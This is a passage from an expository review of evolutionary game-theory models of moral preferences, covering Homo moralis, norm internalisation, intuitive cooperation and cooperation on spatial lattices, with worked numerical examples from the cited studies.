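In other prisoner's dilemmas, *Homo moralis* can cooperate some of the time. In one that Alger and Weibull examined in 2012, two cooperators earn 5 each and two defectors earn 3 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator earns 7 and leaves the cooperator with 2. *Homo moralis* always defects if κ is at most 1/4 and always cooperates if κ is at least 2/3. Between those values it randomises, with a probability of cooperating that depends on κ. At κ = 1/2 it cooperates two thirds of the time.

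Altruism and morality also lead to the same effort at the lake if α and κ are equal. They come apart in the stag hunt. Let a hare be worth 1 and a shared stag R, which is more than 1, and let x and y be the probabilities with which the two hunters go for the stag. A hunter's fitness is then

w(x, y) = xyR + 1 − x.

Suppose everyone hunts hare. An altruist who considers switching to stag sees that it would lose its hare and that the other hunter would gain nothing. It stays with the hare however large its α is. A *Homo moralis* gets 1 from hunting hare and κR from hunting stag, because it gives weight κ to the case in which the other hunter goes for the stag too. It switches if

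κ > 1/R.

Above this threshold, hunting stag is the only equilibrium in a population of *Homo moralis*. Below it, hunting hare is also an equilibrium, so a moderate degree of morality does not guarantee the better outcome. If a hare is worth 2 and a stag 3, R is 3/2 and the threshold for κ is 2/3. Siblings with κ = 1/2 could therefore still keep hunting hares.

When the stag is worth more, the difference between altruists and *Homo moralis* decides which type survives. Suppose hunting stag together pays R = 3, and r = 1/2. Altruists with α = 1/2 can settle on hunting hare and earn 1 each. A few mutants who always hunt stag can then invade, because they meet one another half the time and earn 1.5 on average. *Homo moralis* with κ = 1/2 would never settle on hare. Even when r is below 1/R, altruists are vulnerable at an equilibrium where they choose at random between stag and hare. Alger concludes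 that morality is more robust than altruism, because altruists with α = r are as safe as *Homo moralis* only in some games.

### Relatives who know each other

Relatives often know each other's preferences well, which brings back the effects of visibility. Alger and Weibull found that the stable degree of altruism is then below r if efforts substitute for each other, above r if they reinforce each other, and equal to r if they do neither.

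The size of the shift follows from the same payoff formula as before. Let s be the amount by which a resident changes its effort when the other player's effort rises by one unit, which is k(1 + α)/2. The stability condition becomes

α = (r + s)/(1 + rs).

With r = 0, this reduces to α = s, the condition for strangers who can see each other's preferences. At the lake, where k is −1/2, the stable α is about 0.23 for siblings, compared with −0.2 for strangers. In the joint project, where k is +1/2, it is about 0.77 for siblings, compared with +1/3 for strangers. Kinship turns spite at the lake into mild altruism, but siblings there still care less about each other than their relatedness of 1/2 would suggest.

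Alger uses this result to suggest why generosity within families might vary between regions. Whale hunting in the Arctic probably rewarded joint effort, while one relative's work on a farm may have made another's less necessary. This is a conjecture about past conditions, and the model alone is not evidence that families in these places differ as predicted.

### From fitness to material payoff

In most of the models so far, payoff and fitness are interchangeable. In 2020, Alger, Weibull and the biologist Laurent Lehmann separated them in an island model, in which the population lives in groups and only some individuals migrate. An individual who stays competes with neighbours for a place in the next generation, so a neighbour's material gain can reduce that individual's fitness.

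The theorem still holds in this model if *Homo moralis* preferences are defined over fitness. If they are defined over material payoffs instead, the stable preference has three parts: the agent's own payoff, the payoff it would earn if the other player acted likewise, and a term for the other player's actual payoff. The last term can be positive (altruism) or negative (spite).

Alger considers the version with material payoffs more relevant for social scientists, because laboratory experiments involve sums of money too small to affect anyone's reproduction. In that version, the contrast between altruism and morality is less clear. A person whose fitness-based preference is purely moral may seem to combine morality with altruism or spite when an experimenter measures their choices over money.

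### Who decides who meets whom?

The theorem derives morality from assortativity, but Alger and Weibull state that their matching process is exogenous. If r can change, a full explanation of why morality survives must also explain why like meets like. Kinship and limited migration are good explanations for small communities, but they are less convincing for people who can choose their friends, employers and business partners.

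One response is to let the matching evolve. Newton (2017) did this and found that Kantian preferences can prevail when combined with parochialism, which here means a tendency to match with one's own kind. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2023) goes further and derives the matching from people's choices. In its model, an outcome is stable if no two people would both prefer to leave their partners and play the game with each other. Partners can also agree on who takes which role, for example by tossing a coin.

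Neither selfishness nor a pure concern for the total payoff is reliable under these rules. Selfish agents can get stuck playing inefficiently. Agents who care only about the total play efficiently, but they accept a small share of the payoff indefinitely and so are outcompeted by partners who take the rest. Adding the two concerns together in fixed proportions, as an altruist does, is also unreliable. For every such mixture, Wang and Wu find a game in which it does worse than some rival.

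Two kinds of preference prevail when everyone can see them, and both rank one aim strictly above another. A morally constrained selfish agent insists on efficient play first, then seeks the largest payoff for itself. A parochial efficient agent gets utility only from partners of its own type, and with them it wants the largest total payoff. If preferences are hidden, the morally constrained type can fail, because an agent who leaves a bad partner may end up with an impostor. Parochial agents don't have this problem because they get no utility from a match with an outsider, so the risk of meeting another outsider doesn't deter them from leaving.

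When preferences are hidden, people see only public labels, but they know which types carry each label. Wang and Wu show that in a stable outcome, people match with others who have the same label, and any group that may contain parochial agents plays efficiently. In the donation game, this means that selfish and parochial agents can't share a label, because the selfish ones would defect. The model therefore explains the assortativity that Alger and Weibull assume, but only as the end point of a sorting process that it does not describe in detail. It also suggests a less attractive kind of morality than that of *Homo moralis*, which applies the same test whoever its partner is, because the type that wins here cares about nobody outside its group.

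Cooperators who can credibly commit to cooperating can still lose out to selfish people if the commitment doesn't help them find each other. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model people who let AI agents play a prisoner's dilemma for them. Preferences are hidden and matching is random, but everyone can see whether the other side uses a "moral AI", which can only cooperate, or one that can also defect. In their numerical example, conditional cooperators without AI can't cooperate unless they make up at least half the population. If they make up 40 per cent, everyone defects and earns the same, so selection doesn't change the mix. When moral AI is available, 70 per cent of them adopt it, and the rest become willing to cooperate with the adopters. Selfish people keep the unrestricted version and exploit the adopters. They earn more, so the share of conditional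 cooperators falls towards one sixth, where nobody adopts moral AI. If the other side's AI is visible only half the time, the decline stops at one third. Letting people refuse an interaction can prevent the decline, because in one equilibrium even selfish people adopt moral AI to find willing partners. Other equilibria still favour the selfish.

### Is *Homo moralis* really Kantian?

Alger explains that the formula came out of the mathematics and was named afterwards, because its second term resembles Kant's reasoning. The resemblance is partial. *Homo moralis* universalises an action and judges the result by its own payoff, whereas Kant's test was whether a person could will that everyone follow the same principle.

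Alger and Weibull also prove that inherited strategies lead to essentially the same behaviour as inherited preferences. A stable strategy is one that *Homo moralis* with κ = r would choose, even if the organism using it only follows a fixed rule. The theorem therefore can't establish that anyone reasons about universal laws. Savva and colleagues similarly point out that the kind of cooperation they study can evolve without agents consciously following the Golden Rule.

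The formula also doesn't assume that a *Homo moralis* believes its choice will cause others to copy it. Fosgerau and Weibull (2026) stress this in *Moral Consumers and the Environment*, where they apply the formula to shoppers. If a purchase causes environmental damage worth 10 and the shopper has a κ of 0.3, she buys only if she values the product at more than 3 above its price. (This assumes a large population and a shopper who ignores the government's return of environmental taxes to consumers.) She knows that her choice won't change what other shoppers buy, and the 3 measures how much she cares about an imagined case in which they copy her.

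Alger's best argument for treating the preference as more than a label is that, like any preference, it can guide people in games they have never played. It also differs from altruism in a way that experimenters can test. An altruist may choose differently after learning how well off the other person is, while *Homo moralis* will do so only if the information helps predict what the other person will do. But people who behave alike earn the same payoffs, so selection in a single game can't separate a moralist from someone who makes the same choice for another reason. The case for *Homo moralis* as a motive depends on people having the same preference across many games, and the theorem considers only one game at a time.

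Acting on the universalised payoff also doesn't always help others. Alger and Weibull discuss an example that the economist Ariel Rubinstein suggested. In one country, everyone always takes action A. Two people who both take A earn 0.5 each. If one takes A and the other B, the first earns 2 and the second 1, and if both take B, they earn nothing. A selfish visitor and a completely altruistic one would both take B, which earns the visitor 1 and the local person 2. A *Homo kantiensis* considers what would happen if both chose as it does, and so takes A with probability 0.6. The local person then earns only 1.1 on average.

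The model has most trouble explaining why people give money in one-shot anonymous games, the behaviour that makes moral preferences puzzling. Alger and Weibull expect a person to have a separate degree of morality for each kind of interaction, high within the family and low in a large anonymous market. For strangers who meet at random, r is zero, so the predicted degree of morality, κ, is also zero. People who give in these games must then be applying a morality that evolved for other encounters. Alger and Weibull suggest that participants in experiments may behave as they usually do in similar situations outside the laboratory, but this suggestion is not part of their theorem.

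The formula also can't explain why wording affects people's choices. As Capraro and colleagues point out, if w is a sum of money, the preferences of *Homo moralis* are outcome-based. Calling an option "nice" changes neither what the agent earns nor what it would earn if the other player did the same.

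## Can the tendency to follow moral norms itself evolve?

A person who values an act for being right will sometimes do it even when another act would earn a higher payoff. If payoffs decide which traits spread, norm-followers must gain something that offsets these losses, or the weight they put on doing right should shrink over the generations. The personal-norm formula takes this weight as given. Capraro and Perc suggest that personal norms can come from internalising a culture's values, that is, coming to follow them as ends in themselves, but this doesn't explain why people can internalise values at all.

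The tendency to follow moral norms may evolve because absorbing norms benefits people overall, even if some of the norms do not. Gintis (2004) modelled a single gene that controls the capacity to internalise norms and found that the gene can be evolutionarily stable if those norms generally benefit the people who hold them. Altruistic norms can then "hitchhike" on the useful ones. For example, a child who absorbs nine norms that each bring a lifetime gain of 1 unit, and one altruistic norm that brings a loss of 3, ends up 6 units ahead of a child who absorbs none.

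But a child who absorbed only the nine useful norms would be 9 ahead, so the argument works only if people can't absorb norms selectively. *The whip and the Bible* (Dutta, 2021) makes a similar assumption in an economic model where groups spend resources to instil norms in their members. A group can decide case by case what to punish, but it can't instil a concern for others that applies only in selected cases.

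### Norms in competing groups

Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, let the capacity evolve from almost nothing. In their simulations, people live in groups that face collective tasks, such as overcoming a natural hazard or competing with another group. In each round, a person decides whether to take part (x = 1 or 0) and whether to punish those who don't (y = 1 or 0). They try to choose the combination with the highest value of

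utility = (1 − n) × payoff + n × (v₁x + v₂y).

Here n is the inherited weight on norms, and v₁ and v₂ are the values of taking part and of punishing under those norms. Someone with n = 0 cares only about payoff, while someone with n = 1 always takes part and always punishes.

A norm of punishing can become established more easily than a norm of taking part. Suppose taking part lowers a person's payoff by a net 1, punishing lowers it by 0.1, and v₁ and v₂ are both 1/2. If nobody else punishes, a person takes part only if n is above 2/3, but punishes if n is above 1/6. Once a group's punishers can lower each defector's payoff by more than 1, even members with n = 0 take part.

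*Conform to the norm* (Freiberger, 2017) describes a simulation in which each person lives for 40 rounds. Groups that succeed at their tasks are more likely to survive. Within the surviving groups, the fittest people are more likely to have children, who inherit n with occasional mutations. Everyone starts with an n of at most 0.05. In one run, most people behaved selfishly until shortly before the 2,500th generation. Then n rose sharply, and taking part became widespread among both people who punished and those who did not.

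Selection within groups works against n, because punishers bear a cost that members who take part without punishing avoid. Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010) found that punishers can sometimes overcome this disadvantage if people interact only with their neighbours (*Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions*). Selection between groups favours n, because groups with enough punishers cooperate and outlast the others.

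Gavrilets and Richerson found that internalisation evolved under a wide range of conditions, and much more easily when groups promoted punishment. Promoting only participation was not effective. Intermediate levels of internalisation (n) were usually the most common. Some populations also contained a few "oversocialized" people, who would make extreme sacrifices for their group, and a few "undersocialized" people, whom norms did not affect at all.

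### Vigilantes and conformists

Kido and Takezawa (2024), in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, repeated these simulations with many more combinations of v₁ and v₂, using groups of 16 and moving half of each group's members elsewhere each generation. When the norms' value for punishing was high enough relative to that for cooperating, the average weight on norms settled between 0.2 and 0.4, and more than 80 per cent of people cooperated.

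In the cooperative populations, that average combined vigilantes, who had strongly internalised the norm of punishing, with selfish people, who cooperated to avoid punishment. Most of the cooperation in such a society is therefore weak evidence of the cooperators' motives.

Valuing cooperation too highly reduced it. With v₁ and v₂ both at 0.5, cooperation evolved reliably, but when Kido and Takezawa raised v₁ to 1 and left v₂ at 0.5, only about 3 per cent of people cooperated. They suggest that free riders exploit people who have internalised a norm of cooperating, so the capacity to internalise norms disappears before it can support punishment.

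So much migration would normally make selection between groups very weak, because it mixes their genes. In these simulations the groups remained genetically similar, but their behaviour diverged. A few additional vigilantes could turn a group of defectors into a group of cooperators, so selection had large differences between groups to act on.

Kido and Takezawa also gave people a weight on descriptive norms, which made them want to do what most of their group did. This weight stayed close to zero if it started there. But it may have evolved earlier for other reasons, since copying the majority is a good way to learn in a changing environment. When the simulations began with an average weight of 0.3, about 60 per cent of people cooperated even if the injunctive norms attached no value to cooperating or punishing. In many runs, punishment later replaced conformity as the reason people cooperated.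 The result depends on people starting life with random behaviour. If they copy their parents instead, conformity can keep a population of defectors from ever changing.

A few norm-followers can change how others behave. In *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize* (2021), people who internalised norms always remained a small minority and did not necessarily cooperate more than others. Under some conditions, they still raised average cooperation considerably by setting off periods of high cooperation and making them last longer. *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies* combines norm internalisation with fights between pairs of group members over what the group has produced. The simulated societies start out egalitarian and become both cooperative and hierarchical, so norm-following can evolve without making a society fair.

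### When norms follow behaviour

In the simulations of Gavrilets and Richerson and of Kido and Takezawa, attachment to norms evolves, but the values that the injunctive norms place on taking part and punishing stay fixed. In 2021 Gavrilets published a model with the opposite arrangement, in which people have fixed weights but their norms and beliefs change as they interact. Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez (2024), in *Modelling social norms*, write its utility function as

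utility = A₀ × payoff − ½[A₁(x − y)² + A₂(x − ỹ)² + A₃(x − x̃)² + A₄(x − G)²].

The action x can be any amount, such as a contribution to a common project. The other quantities are the standards a person may want to meet: their own norm (y), what they think others approve of (ỹ), what they expect others to do (x̃), and what an authority recommends (G). The weights A₁ to A₄ determine how much departing from each standard bothers them.

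After acting and seeing what the others did, each person revises their norm:

new norm = y + d₁(x − y) + d₂(X − y) + d₃(G − y),

where X is the others' average action and d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the speeds of adjustment. The d₁ term represents cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs, which people can relieve by changing the beliefs. Similar equations govern the two beliefs about other people. People assume that others think as they do, but they also learn from what others do.

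Suppose, for example, that the most profitable contribution is 2, but a person thinks it right to contribute 8. If they care equally about payoff and their own norm, and payoff falls with the square of the distance from 2, they contribute 5. If they then move their norm a fifth of the way towards what they contributed, it falls to 7.4, and their next contribution is 4.7. After 20 rounds, the norm is about 2.7 and the contribution about 2.4.

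The full model behaves much like this when payoffs are quadratic. If there is no authority and nobody refuses to change, average behaviour approaches whatever maximises individual payoffs, and people come to hold norms and beliefs that justify it. This result counts against the idea that personal norms alone can sustain sacrifice. Norms influence behaviour at first, but if people adjust their norms to fit their conduct, self-interest gradually reshapes both.

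An authority can keep a population away from the selfish outcome, but its messages can also backfire. People asked to take less from a shared resource may take more because they expect others to comply. Moral pressure can also fail in another way, which Gavrilets and colleagues illustrate with a model by the economist Matthew Rabin. In the model, making people more uncomfortable about immoral acts can increase such acts, because people relieve the discomfort by persuading themselves that the acts are acceptable.

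The 2021 model has some empirical support. Denis Tverskoi and colleagues compared it with data from a long experiment in which people shared a common resource, and the simulated averages closely followed the observed ones. This is a fairly lenient test, because the simulations used parameters estimated from the experiment and each participant's actual starting point. According to the estimates in *Disentangling material, social, and cognitive determinants of human behavior and beliefs*, messages greatly reduced the weight people gave to their personal norms and increased the weight they gave to conformity. If weights can change this much within an experiment, treating them as fixed traits is a considerable simplification.

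### Generosity as a habit

People may give to strangers without any attachment to norms. David Rand and colleagues proposed the social heuristics hypothesis, which holds that people develop habits that usually work well in daily life and carry those habits into unusual situations, including laboratory games. Bear and Rand (2016), in *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation*, examined whether selection would produce such people.

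The agents in this model play prisoner's dilemmas, some one-shot and others with future consequences. An agent can respond intuitively, doing the same thing in both kinds of game, or sacrifice some payoff to deliberate and learn which kind it is in. The amount it must sacrifice varies from one encounter to the next, and each agent inherits a limit on how much it will give up.

Suppose that in a donation game, a share p of encounters have future consequences, and that in these encounters two cooperators earn 2 each, but both earn nothing if either defects. If everyone else cooperates in these encounters, an agent that always cooperates without deliberating gains 2 in each of them and loses 1 in each of the rest. Intuitive cooperation is therefore advantageous if 2p is greater than 1 − p, which means p must be above 1/3. For any benefit b and cost c of cooperating, the threshold is c/b.

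Deliberation helps an intuitive cooperator only when the game is one-shot, because the agent can then defect and save the cost of cooperating, which is 1. Before deliberating, the agent doesn't know which type of game it is in, so deliberation has an expected value of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the game is repeated. If p is 0.6, the agent deliberates whenever that costs less than 0.4. If deliberation costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it deliberates 40 per cent of the time and cooperates in the other 60 per cent of one-shot games. When p is higher, it deliberates less and cooperates in a larger share of one-shot games.

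Intuitive defection is also stable, whatever the value of p, because nobody gains by cooperating alone. Bear and Rand found that selection favoured only two types: agents who always defect by intuition, and intuitive cooperators who switch to defection when deliberation shows that defection benefits them. It never favoured agents who used deliberation to overcome an impulse to defect.

*A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017) showed that this last result depends on how the cost of deliberation varies. Suppose the cost is 0.1 half the time and 0.9 the other half, and p is 0.4. Consider a population that defects by intuition but deliberates when the cost is 0.1, and then cooperates if the game has a future. Half of an agent's partners will cooperate in such a game, so deliberation is worth 0.4 × 1/2 × 2 = 0.4, which is more than 0.1 but less than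 0.9. Cooperating without deliberating would lose 0.2 on average, so the population is stable. Deliberation can therefore make agents more cooperative as well as less. Who meets whom also matters, according to the title of a 2018 extension, *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation*.

### Do people cooperate before they think?

Experimenters test the hypothesis by making people decide quickly, distracting them with another task or encouraging them to trust their intuition. *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (Rand, 2016) combined 67 such studies, with 17,647 participants in total, and found no sign of publication bias. According to a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, intuition increased cooperation only in games where defecting was always the most profitable choice. This fits Bear and Rand's model, in which deliberation undermines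 cooperation only when cooperating isn't in a person's interest.

Later evidence is mixed. *Is intuition really cooperative?*, published in 2018, reported support for the hypothesis from improved tests, while *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis* notes that some replications found no evidence of intuitive cooperation. The hypothesis is compatible with some failed replications, because it predicts that people who live where defection benefits them will defect intuitively. A fair test therefore has to measure what participants are used to.

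*Rethinking spontaneous giving* found that extreme time pressure and mental exhaustion made people more self-regarding. It suggests that people need to think a little to recognise that a new situation resembles a familiar one, so cooperation might first rise and then fall as they think more. This is possible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since pressure could then increase or reduce giving depending on its strength.

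The social heuristics account probably explains some generosity in one-shot games, but it doesn't replace the moral preference account. Capraro and his co-authors made players in the dictator game more generous by asking them what was morally right. If giving were only a misapplied habit, people should give less when they stop to think about it. Both explanations can also be true together, because a habit of cooperating may become a personal norm that people still endorse after reflection.

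Bear and Rand conclude in an article for the website Evonomics that institutions can encourage generosity by making cooperation beneficial in everyday life. People would then come to cooperate by default, even when they gain nothing from it.

### Conduct in one game, treatment in another

A person's habits can carry over from one situation to another, and other people can also carry information between situations. *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms* (Salahshour, 2022) models individuals who play two games and base their choice in the second on what their opponent did in the first. They may face the same opponent in both games, or different opponents about whom they have information. Salahshour presents this as a way for moral norms of cooperation to evolve.

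Suppose people play the donation game and then a stag hunt in which a hare is worth 2 and a shared stag 4. Two people who both cooperated in the donation game hunt stag together, and any other pair hunts hare. A defector saves 1 by not donating but loses 2 in the hunt. Unlike punishing a defector, hunting hare with one requires no sacrifice, because someone who expects their partner to hunt hare does best by hunting hare too. A community could therefore enforce a norm in one part of life through the way its members coordinate in another. But following the norm here raises a person's own payoff, so the example doesn't show that anyone would come to value it for its own sake or follow it when nobody could find out.

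*Perceptual Rationality* (Salahshour, 2025) models the evolution of how people perceive the costs and benefits of contributing to a public good. A person contributes if they perceive the benefit to themselves as greater than the cost, even if the true benefit is smaller than the cost. In this model, a mistaken belief about payoffs can therefore lead someone to contribute at a loss, as a moral preference could. People may also take account of their group's perceptions. Someone who privately values contributing at −0.2, in a group whose other members value it at 0.6 on average, contributes if they give the two views equal weight. Salahshour found that selection could maintain several types of people, some of whom exploit others, and that this diversity often reduced contributions.

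### Where the norms come from

Norms can spread and persist without being good for anyone. Gavrilets and colleagues describe models in which people uphold a norm they privately dislike, and punish others for breaking it, because they fear disapproval. Gintis argued that, among norms that disadvantage the individuals who follow them, competition between groups should favour those that help the group over those that harm it. A simulation testing this argument would need to let helpful and harmful norms compete while people's willingness to follow them also evolved.

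Few models let both moral norms and the tendency to follow them evolve. *Cultural tightness and social cohesion under evolving norms* (2025) comes close, because actions, expressed beliefs and the weights people put on norms evolve together in the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. The model has many evolutionarily stable outcomes, which differ in how closely people follow norms and how united the society is, so it doesn't predict a single level of attachment to norms. In Alger and Weibull's theorem, by contrast, assortativity fixes the degree of morality. The 2025 model also shows that stricter norms can accompany worsening material conditions.

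Even here, the modeller decides in advance what a norm can be about. Real communities invent rules about food, marriage, revenge and the treatment of outsiders, and people disposed to follow norms are exposed to all of them. Whether that disposition benefits them depends on which norms are present, and which norms spread depends on how readily people adopt them. Kido and Takezawa simulated 121 combinations of norm values, each in a separate population, so the norms never competed with one another. They suggest that future research examine competition between societies with different, evolving norms.

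## What happens when unselfish agents live among neighbours?

In most of the models so far, players can meet anyone, or at least anyone in their group. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May instead placed players of the prisoner's dilemma on a square grid, where each one played only with its neighbours and then copied whichever of them had earned the most. Cooperators survived in clusters because, as Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) explain in *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, those inside a cluster earned more from one another than defectors could earn at its edge.

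Nowak and May's players had fixed strategies and did not care about others. In later models, players on a grid cared about their neighbours, and in some of these models that concern could spread or die out.

### A simulation step by step

Szabó and Szolnoki simulated a square lattice at least 400 sites wide, which means at least 160,000 players. Opposite edges are joined, so nobody lives at a border. Each player either cooperates with all four of its nearest neighbours or defects against all of them. At the start, a random half of the players cooperate. The simulation then repeats the following steps:

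1. The computer picks a player at random.
2. It adds up the player's utility from its four games, with a weight of 1 − Q on the player's own payoffs and Q on the neighbours' payoffs from the same games.
3. It calculates what the utility would be if the player made the opposite choice and the neighbours kept theirs.
4. The player switches with probability 1 / (1 + exp[(current utility − alternative utility) / K]), where the noise, K, is 0.25.

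The last formula looks like the copying rule used by Szabó and Tőke, but here the player compares its own two options instead of imitating a neighbour. Researchers call this myopic best response because the player takes its neighbours' current choices as given and does not look ahead. Once the pattern has settled, Szabó and Szolnoki measure the share of cooperators separately on the "white" and "black" squares, arranged as on a chessboard, to detect any alternating pattern.

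The donation game fits this model once its payoffs are divided by 2, so that mutual cooperation is worth 1. A defector who meets a cooperator then gets T = 1.5, and the cooperator gets S = −0.5. A selfish player gains 0.5 from each neighbour by defecting, or 2 in total, so when a selfish cooperator's turn comes, it switches to defection with probability 0.9997. At Q = 1/3, cooperating is better by 1/6 per neighbour. A defector whose turn comes then switches to cooperation with probability 0.935, and about 6.5 per cent of players are defecting at any moment.

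These numbers are the same whatever the neighbours do, so the lattice makes no difference in the donation game under this rule. Players start to favour cooperation at Q = 1/4, just as they would in isolated pairs. A lattice can matter only in games where the better choice depends on what others choose.

### When everyone cares equally

Szabó and Szolnoki varied T and S to cover all the main two-choice games. When noise is low, selfish players (Q = 0) end up in general defection throughout the prisoner's dilemma and in much of the stag hunt region. At Q = 1/3, general defection occurs over a smaller range of payoffs.

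The stag hunt shows how neighbours can help cooperation. Suppose a hare is worth 2 and a shared stag 3. As in isolated pairs, an altruist surrounded by hare hunters has no reason to switch to stag. But a random start produces patches of stag hunters and patches of hare hunters. Which patches grow depends on the players at corners of the border, who have two neighbours of each kind. If such a player is selfish, hunting stag is worth 6 and hunting hare is worth 8, so the hare patches expand. At Q = 1/3, hunting stag is worth 7.33 and hunting hare 6.67, so the stag patches expand. The direction of expansion changes at Q = 1/4.

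At Q = 1/2, general defection disappears, and at low noise the population reaches the highest possible total payoff. *Evolutionary potential games on lattices* (2015) uses this contrast to define a social dilemma as a game in which selfish and fraternal players prefer different equilibria.

A mix of cooperators and defectors can earn more in total than universal cooperation. If T + S is greater than 2, a cooperator and a defector together earn more than two cooperators, and fraternal players arrange themselves in a chessboard pattern. With T = 3 and S = −0.5, for example, each defector earns 12 from its four games and each cooperator loses 2. The average is 5, compared with 4 if everyone cooperated. Fraternal players accept this because they value each game as if they split the proceeds. If they don't actually split them, the defecting half of the population keeps its gains and the cooperating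 half is left with a loss.

In *Social dilemma alleviated by sharing the gains with immediate neighbors* (2014), each player gives a fixed fraction of its earnings to its nearest neighbours, split equally, and players imitate neighbours who end up with more. An effective payoff matrix can't represent this sharing, because what a player receives depends partly on the games its neighbours played with others.

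### When concern for others can change

Szabó and Szolnoki's model can't show whether concern for others would spread, because Q is fixed. Three later models let selfish and unselfish types compete, and they differ in what makes a type successful.

*Coexistence of fraternity and egoism for spatial social dilemmas* (Szabó, Szolnoki and Czakó, 2013) gives a model in which each player is either egoistic (Q = 0) or fraternal (Q = 1/2), and either cooperates or defects. On its turn, a player considers one of the four combinations of character and strategy at random and tends to adopt it if that would raise its utility. At low noise, two of the four types always survive, one egoistic and one fraternal. In much of the prisoner's dilemma region, egoistic defectors and fraternal cooperators alternate in a chessboard pattern. General defection remains only where S is below −T, so that a cooperator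 loses more to a defector than the defector gains.

The donation game falls in the chessboard region. With its original payoffs, each defector earns 12 from its four cooperating neighbours, and each cooperator loses 4. The cooperators stay as they are because a fraternal player values each game with a defecting neighbour at 1, half of the joint payoff of 2. Its utility is therefore 4, compared with 0 if it defected. If it became an egoist but kept cooperating, its utility would fall to −4, although its material payoff would be the same.

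Fraternity survives in this model only in a weak sense, because players keep a character if it makes them more satisfied with their situation. In indirect evolution, by contrast, material payoffs determine which preferences spread. If types multiplied according to payoff, the fraternal cooperators on this chessboard would disappear. The model is better read as an account of how exploited people might come to accept their position than of how selection could favour fraternity.

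A similar problem affects *Competition between self- and other-regarding preferences in resolving social dilemmas*, in which Wang and Szolnoki (2024) simulated public goods games on a lattice of 300 by 300 players. Each player takes part in five overlapping groups of five, one centred on itself and one on each neighbour. Players imitate their neighbours with a noise of 0.1. A self-regarding player compares its own payoff with a neighbour's. A fully other-regarding player compares the payoffs of the players around it with the payoffs of those around that neighbour. A player that imitates a neighbour copies both its choice and its preference.

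When self-regarding and other-regarding cooperators are equally productive, concern for others lowers the contribution multiplier at which cooperation takes over. Other-regarding cooperators can displace self-regarding ones even when the self-regarding cooperators' contributions are multiplied by more. Other-regarding defectors die out because defecting does nothing for their neighbours.

If self-regarding cooperators are slightly more productive than other-regarding ones, both can coexist with self-regarding defectors in a continuing cycle. Wang and Szolnoki illustrate this with a multiplier of 4 for self-regarding contributions and 3.5 for other-regarding ones. Self-regarding cooperators take territory from other-regarding cooperators but are worse at containing defectors, who spread through the captured area. Other-regarding cooperators then retake it from the defectors. Making self-regarding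 cooperators more productive can therefore reduce overall cooperation.

Wang and Szolnoki confirmed the main pattern mathematically for an infinite, well-mixed population, where it is easier to see why other-regarding cooperators do so well. With groups of five, self-regarding cooperators need a multiplier above 5, while fully other-regarding ones need only 2.5. If the multiplier is 3, a contributor gets back 0.6 of each unit and earns 0.4 less than a defector in the same position. A self-regarding defector who meets an other-regarding cooperator copies it with probability 0.018. The cooperator, who takes into account the 0.6 that its contribution brings each companion, copies the defector with probability 0.0025. Conversions to cooperation are therefore about seven times as frequent as conversions to defection, even though defectors earn more.

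Other-regarding players thus succeed because they are reluctant to imitate selfish ones. Some values may persist in a culture in this way, since people who hold a value may judge the alternatives by it. But the result depends on measuring success by the players' own preferences, and it does not show that caring about others increases a player's material payoff.

### Offspring who stay close to home

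Grund, Waloszek and Helbing (2013), in *How Natural Selection Can Create Both Self- and Other-Regarding Preferences*, treated utility and reproductive success as separate quantities. They simulated agents on a grid of 30 by 30 sites, 60 per cent of them occupied. Each agent plays a prisoner's dilemma with everyone on the eight surrounding sites. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gains 1.1 and the cooperator loses 1. Each agent inherits a "friendliness", which corresponds to Q, and chooses the move that maximises its own utility given its neighbours' last moves.

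In each period, an agent dies with probability 0.05, and the child of a survivor replaces it. A survivor's chance of being the parent is proportional to its material payoff alone. One child in 20 has a mutated level of friendliness, which is below the parent's with probability 0.8. Grund and colleagues also start the simulation with everyone completely selfish and defecting, so the conditions are unfavourable to concern for others.

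Selfishness persists if agents' children settle at random, but if they take the empty site nearest their parent, friendliness stays rare for some time and then spreads through the population within a few generations.

The sudden change happens because agents respond to one another. An agent with a friendliness above 0.48 is an "idealist", who cooperates even when everyone around it defects. An agent between 0.05 and 0.48 cooperates if enough of its neighbours did so in the last round. With five neighbours, an agent with a friendliness of 0.4 needs only one cooperator among them, while an agent at 0.3 needs three. A single idealist can therefore lead its friendliest neighbours to cooperate, and their cooperation can then bring in others. Idealists usually earn little and leave no offspring, but one born among moderately friendly agents can get the whole neighbourhood to cooperate and raise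 everyone's payoff there.

In Grund and colleagues' model, children who settle beside their parents have relatives as neighbours, so friendly agents meet each other more often than they would by chance. Local reproduction is therefore a source of assortativity, much like limited migration in Alger and Weibull's examples, and it would be surprising if selfishness had prevailed under those conditions. Grund and colleagues overstate the difference between their model and the usual mechanisms that favour unselfishness when they say it needs none of them, including genetic favouritism.

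The dilemma in this model is also mild, because an agent gains only 0.1 by defecting against a cooperator. The transition still occurs in simulations when the payoff for exploiting a cooperator rises from 1.1 to about 1.3, if enough children stay near their parents. But the chain reaction requires agents who cooperate only when others do. A simple weight on the other player's payoff can't produce such agents in the donation game, so clusters of unconditional cooperators would have to spread there without the chain reaction.

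### Moralists and immoralists

Helbing and colleagues took the other approach to modelling morality, which is to make it a fixed strategy. Their players also take part in overlapping public goods games with groups of five, and each has one of four strategies:

| Strategy | Contributes? | Punishes defectors? |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Yes | No |
| Moralist | Yes | Yes |
| Defector | No | No |
| Immoralist | No | Yes |

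Because cooperators avoid the cost of punishing, they displace the moralists in a well-mixed population, and defectors then displace them.

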